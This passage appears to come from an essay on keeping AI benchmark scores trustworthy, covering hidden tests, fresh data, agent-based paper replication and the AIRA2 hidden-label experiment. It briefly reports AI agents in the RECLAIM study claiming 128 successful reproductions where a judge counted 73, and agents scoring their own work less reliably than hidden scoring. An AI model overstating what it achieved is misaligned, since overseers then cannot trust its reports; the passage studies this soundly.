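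Limiting the number of scores each participant can receive doesn't limit the total. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

### Fresh data

New test cases collected after the work is finished are the best protection against both leakage and memorisation, because the model cannot have learned them. The main drawback is the work of labelling them. If a model scores about 85%, a reviewer needs about 5,000 new cases for an 80% chance of detecting that the old score is two points too high, even if the old test set was equally large. At two minutes per X-ray, a doctor would need about 170 hours to label that many. The result can still be misleading if the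 new cases are harder than the old ones, as they were for ImageNet.

Recent public contests are a cheaper source of unseen test tasks. *TML-Bench* (2026) used Kaggle competitions that began in late October 2025 or later, tested only models whose training data ended before then, and switched off internet access. Testing newer models will require newer competitions. A new competition can also use data that has been public for years, which models may have seen in training.

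### Replication by a separate team or agent

Another researcher or agent can repeat the work from the published description. In *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), four agents each tried to reproduce one main result from each of 100 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers when the researchers had released their code, data and trained model. The best success rate was 27% when the agent had to train the model itself and 15% when the researchers had released no code.

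A run cost $12.21 on average, which works out to $66 per successful reproduction. A separate language model judged success from the logs. The agents claimed 128 successes, but the judge counted only 73, including some that the agents had not claimed.

When success rates are this low, a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the paper is wrong. Suppose 10% of papers report a wrong result that no agent can reproduce, and an agent reproduces 41% of the sound ones. A failed attempt then raises the chance that the paper is wrong from 10% to about 16%. If the agent reproduces only 15% of sound papers, the chance rises to less than 12%. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent followed the method but did not get the published number, and Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell whether the agent, the paper or chance was responsible. They left out models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because of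 cost, so higher success rates may already be possible.

A success can also be misleading, because an agent that reruns the released code repeats any leak in it. To expose such a leak, the agent has to write its own code and preferably use new data, and the agents in this study did worst at this.

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face's public challenge *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) invited people to have coding agents reproduce papers from ICML, another leading conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one false or disputed claim in 23% of the papers. One confirmed problem was an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that makes all the texts in a batch the same length. But independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, and some claimed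 refutations turned out to be wrong, so people still had to settle such disputes.

### Do hidden tests slow research?

Researchers may object that hidden tests deprive them of data and make it harder to understand why a model fails. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the first objection. Its agents competed in 30 past Kaggle contests. The system used 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% to score programs during the search and 10% to choose the final one. The agents never saw the labels in the last two parts, and a separate container calculated the scores. In comparison runs, the agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores.

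| Time | Average percentile rank, hidden labels | Average percentile rank, agents' own scores |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 71.8% | 56.8% |
| 72 hours | 76.0% | 56.3% |

The agents did better with hidden labels even though they had less training data, so reliable scores helped more than the extra data did. They also kept improving after the first day. The paper's text reports gains of 13.0 and 18.4 points, slightly smaller than those in this table.

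The experiment changed several things at once, so hiding the labels may not have caused the whole gain. Choosing the final program by its search score worked almost as well as using the untouched 10%. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that lucky splits and other noise, rather than overfitting, had caused most of the earlier trouble. They also saw scoring bugs that gave a perfect validation score however the data were split, which ended any useful progress in those runs. Limiting the number of scores can slow research, but hiding labels need not slow it much, because the agents in this experiment still received a score for every program they submitted.

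The objection that hidden tests may be faulty is harder to answer. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that the hidden final phase of a contest for AI agents disagreed with the public leaderboard. The mismatch doesn't show which of the two is wrong, since the entrants may have tuned their agents to the public tasks, or the hidden tasks may have been faulty or just different. To find out, somebody has to read the hidden tests, as Hu and colleagues read SciCode's problems when they found 263 defects. The organisers can give outside specialists access before the contest and publish the tests afterwards, although publishing them makes them useless for testing later models.
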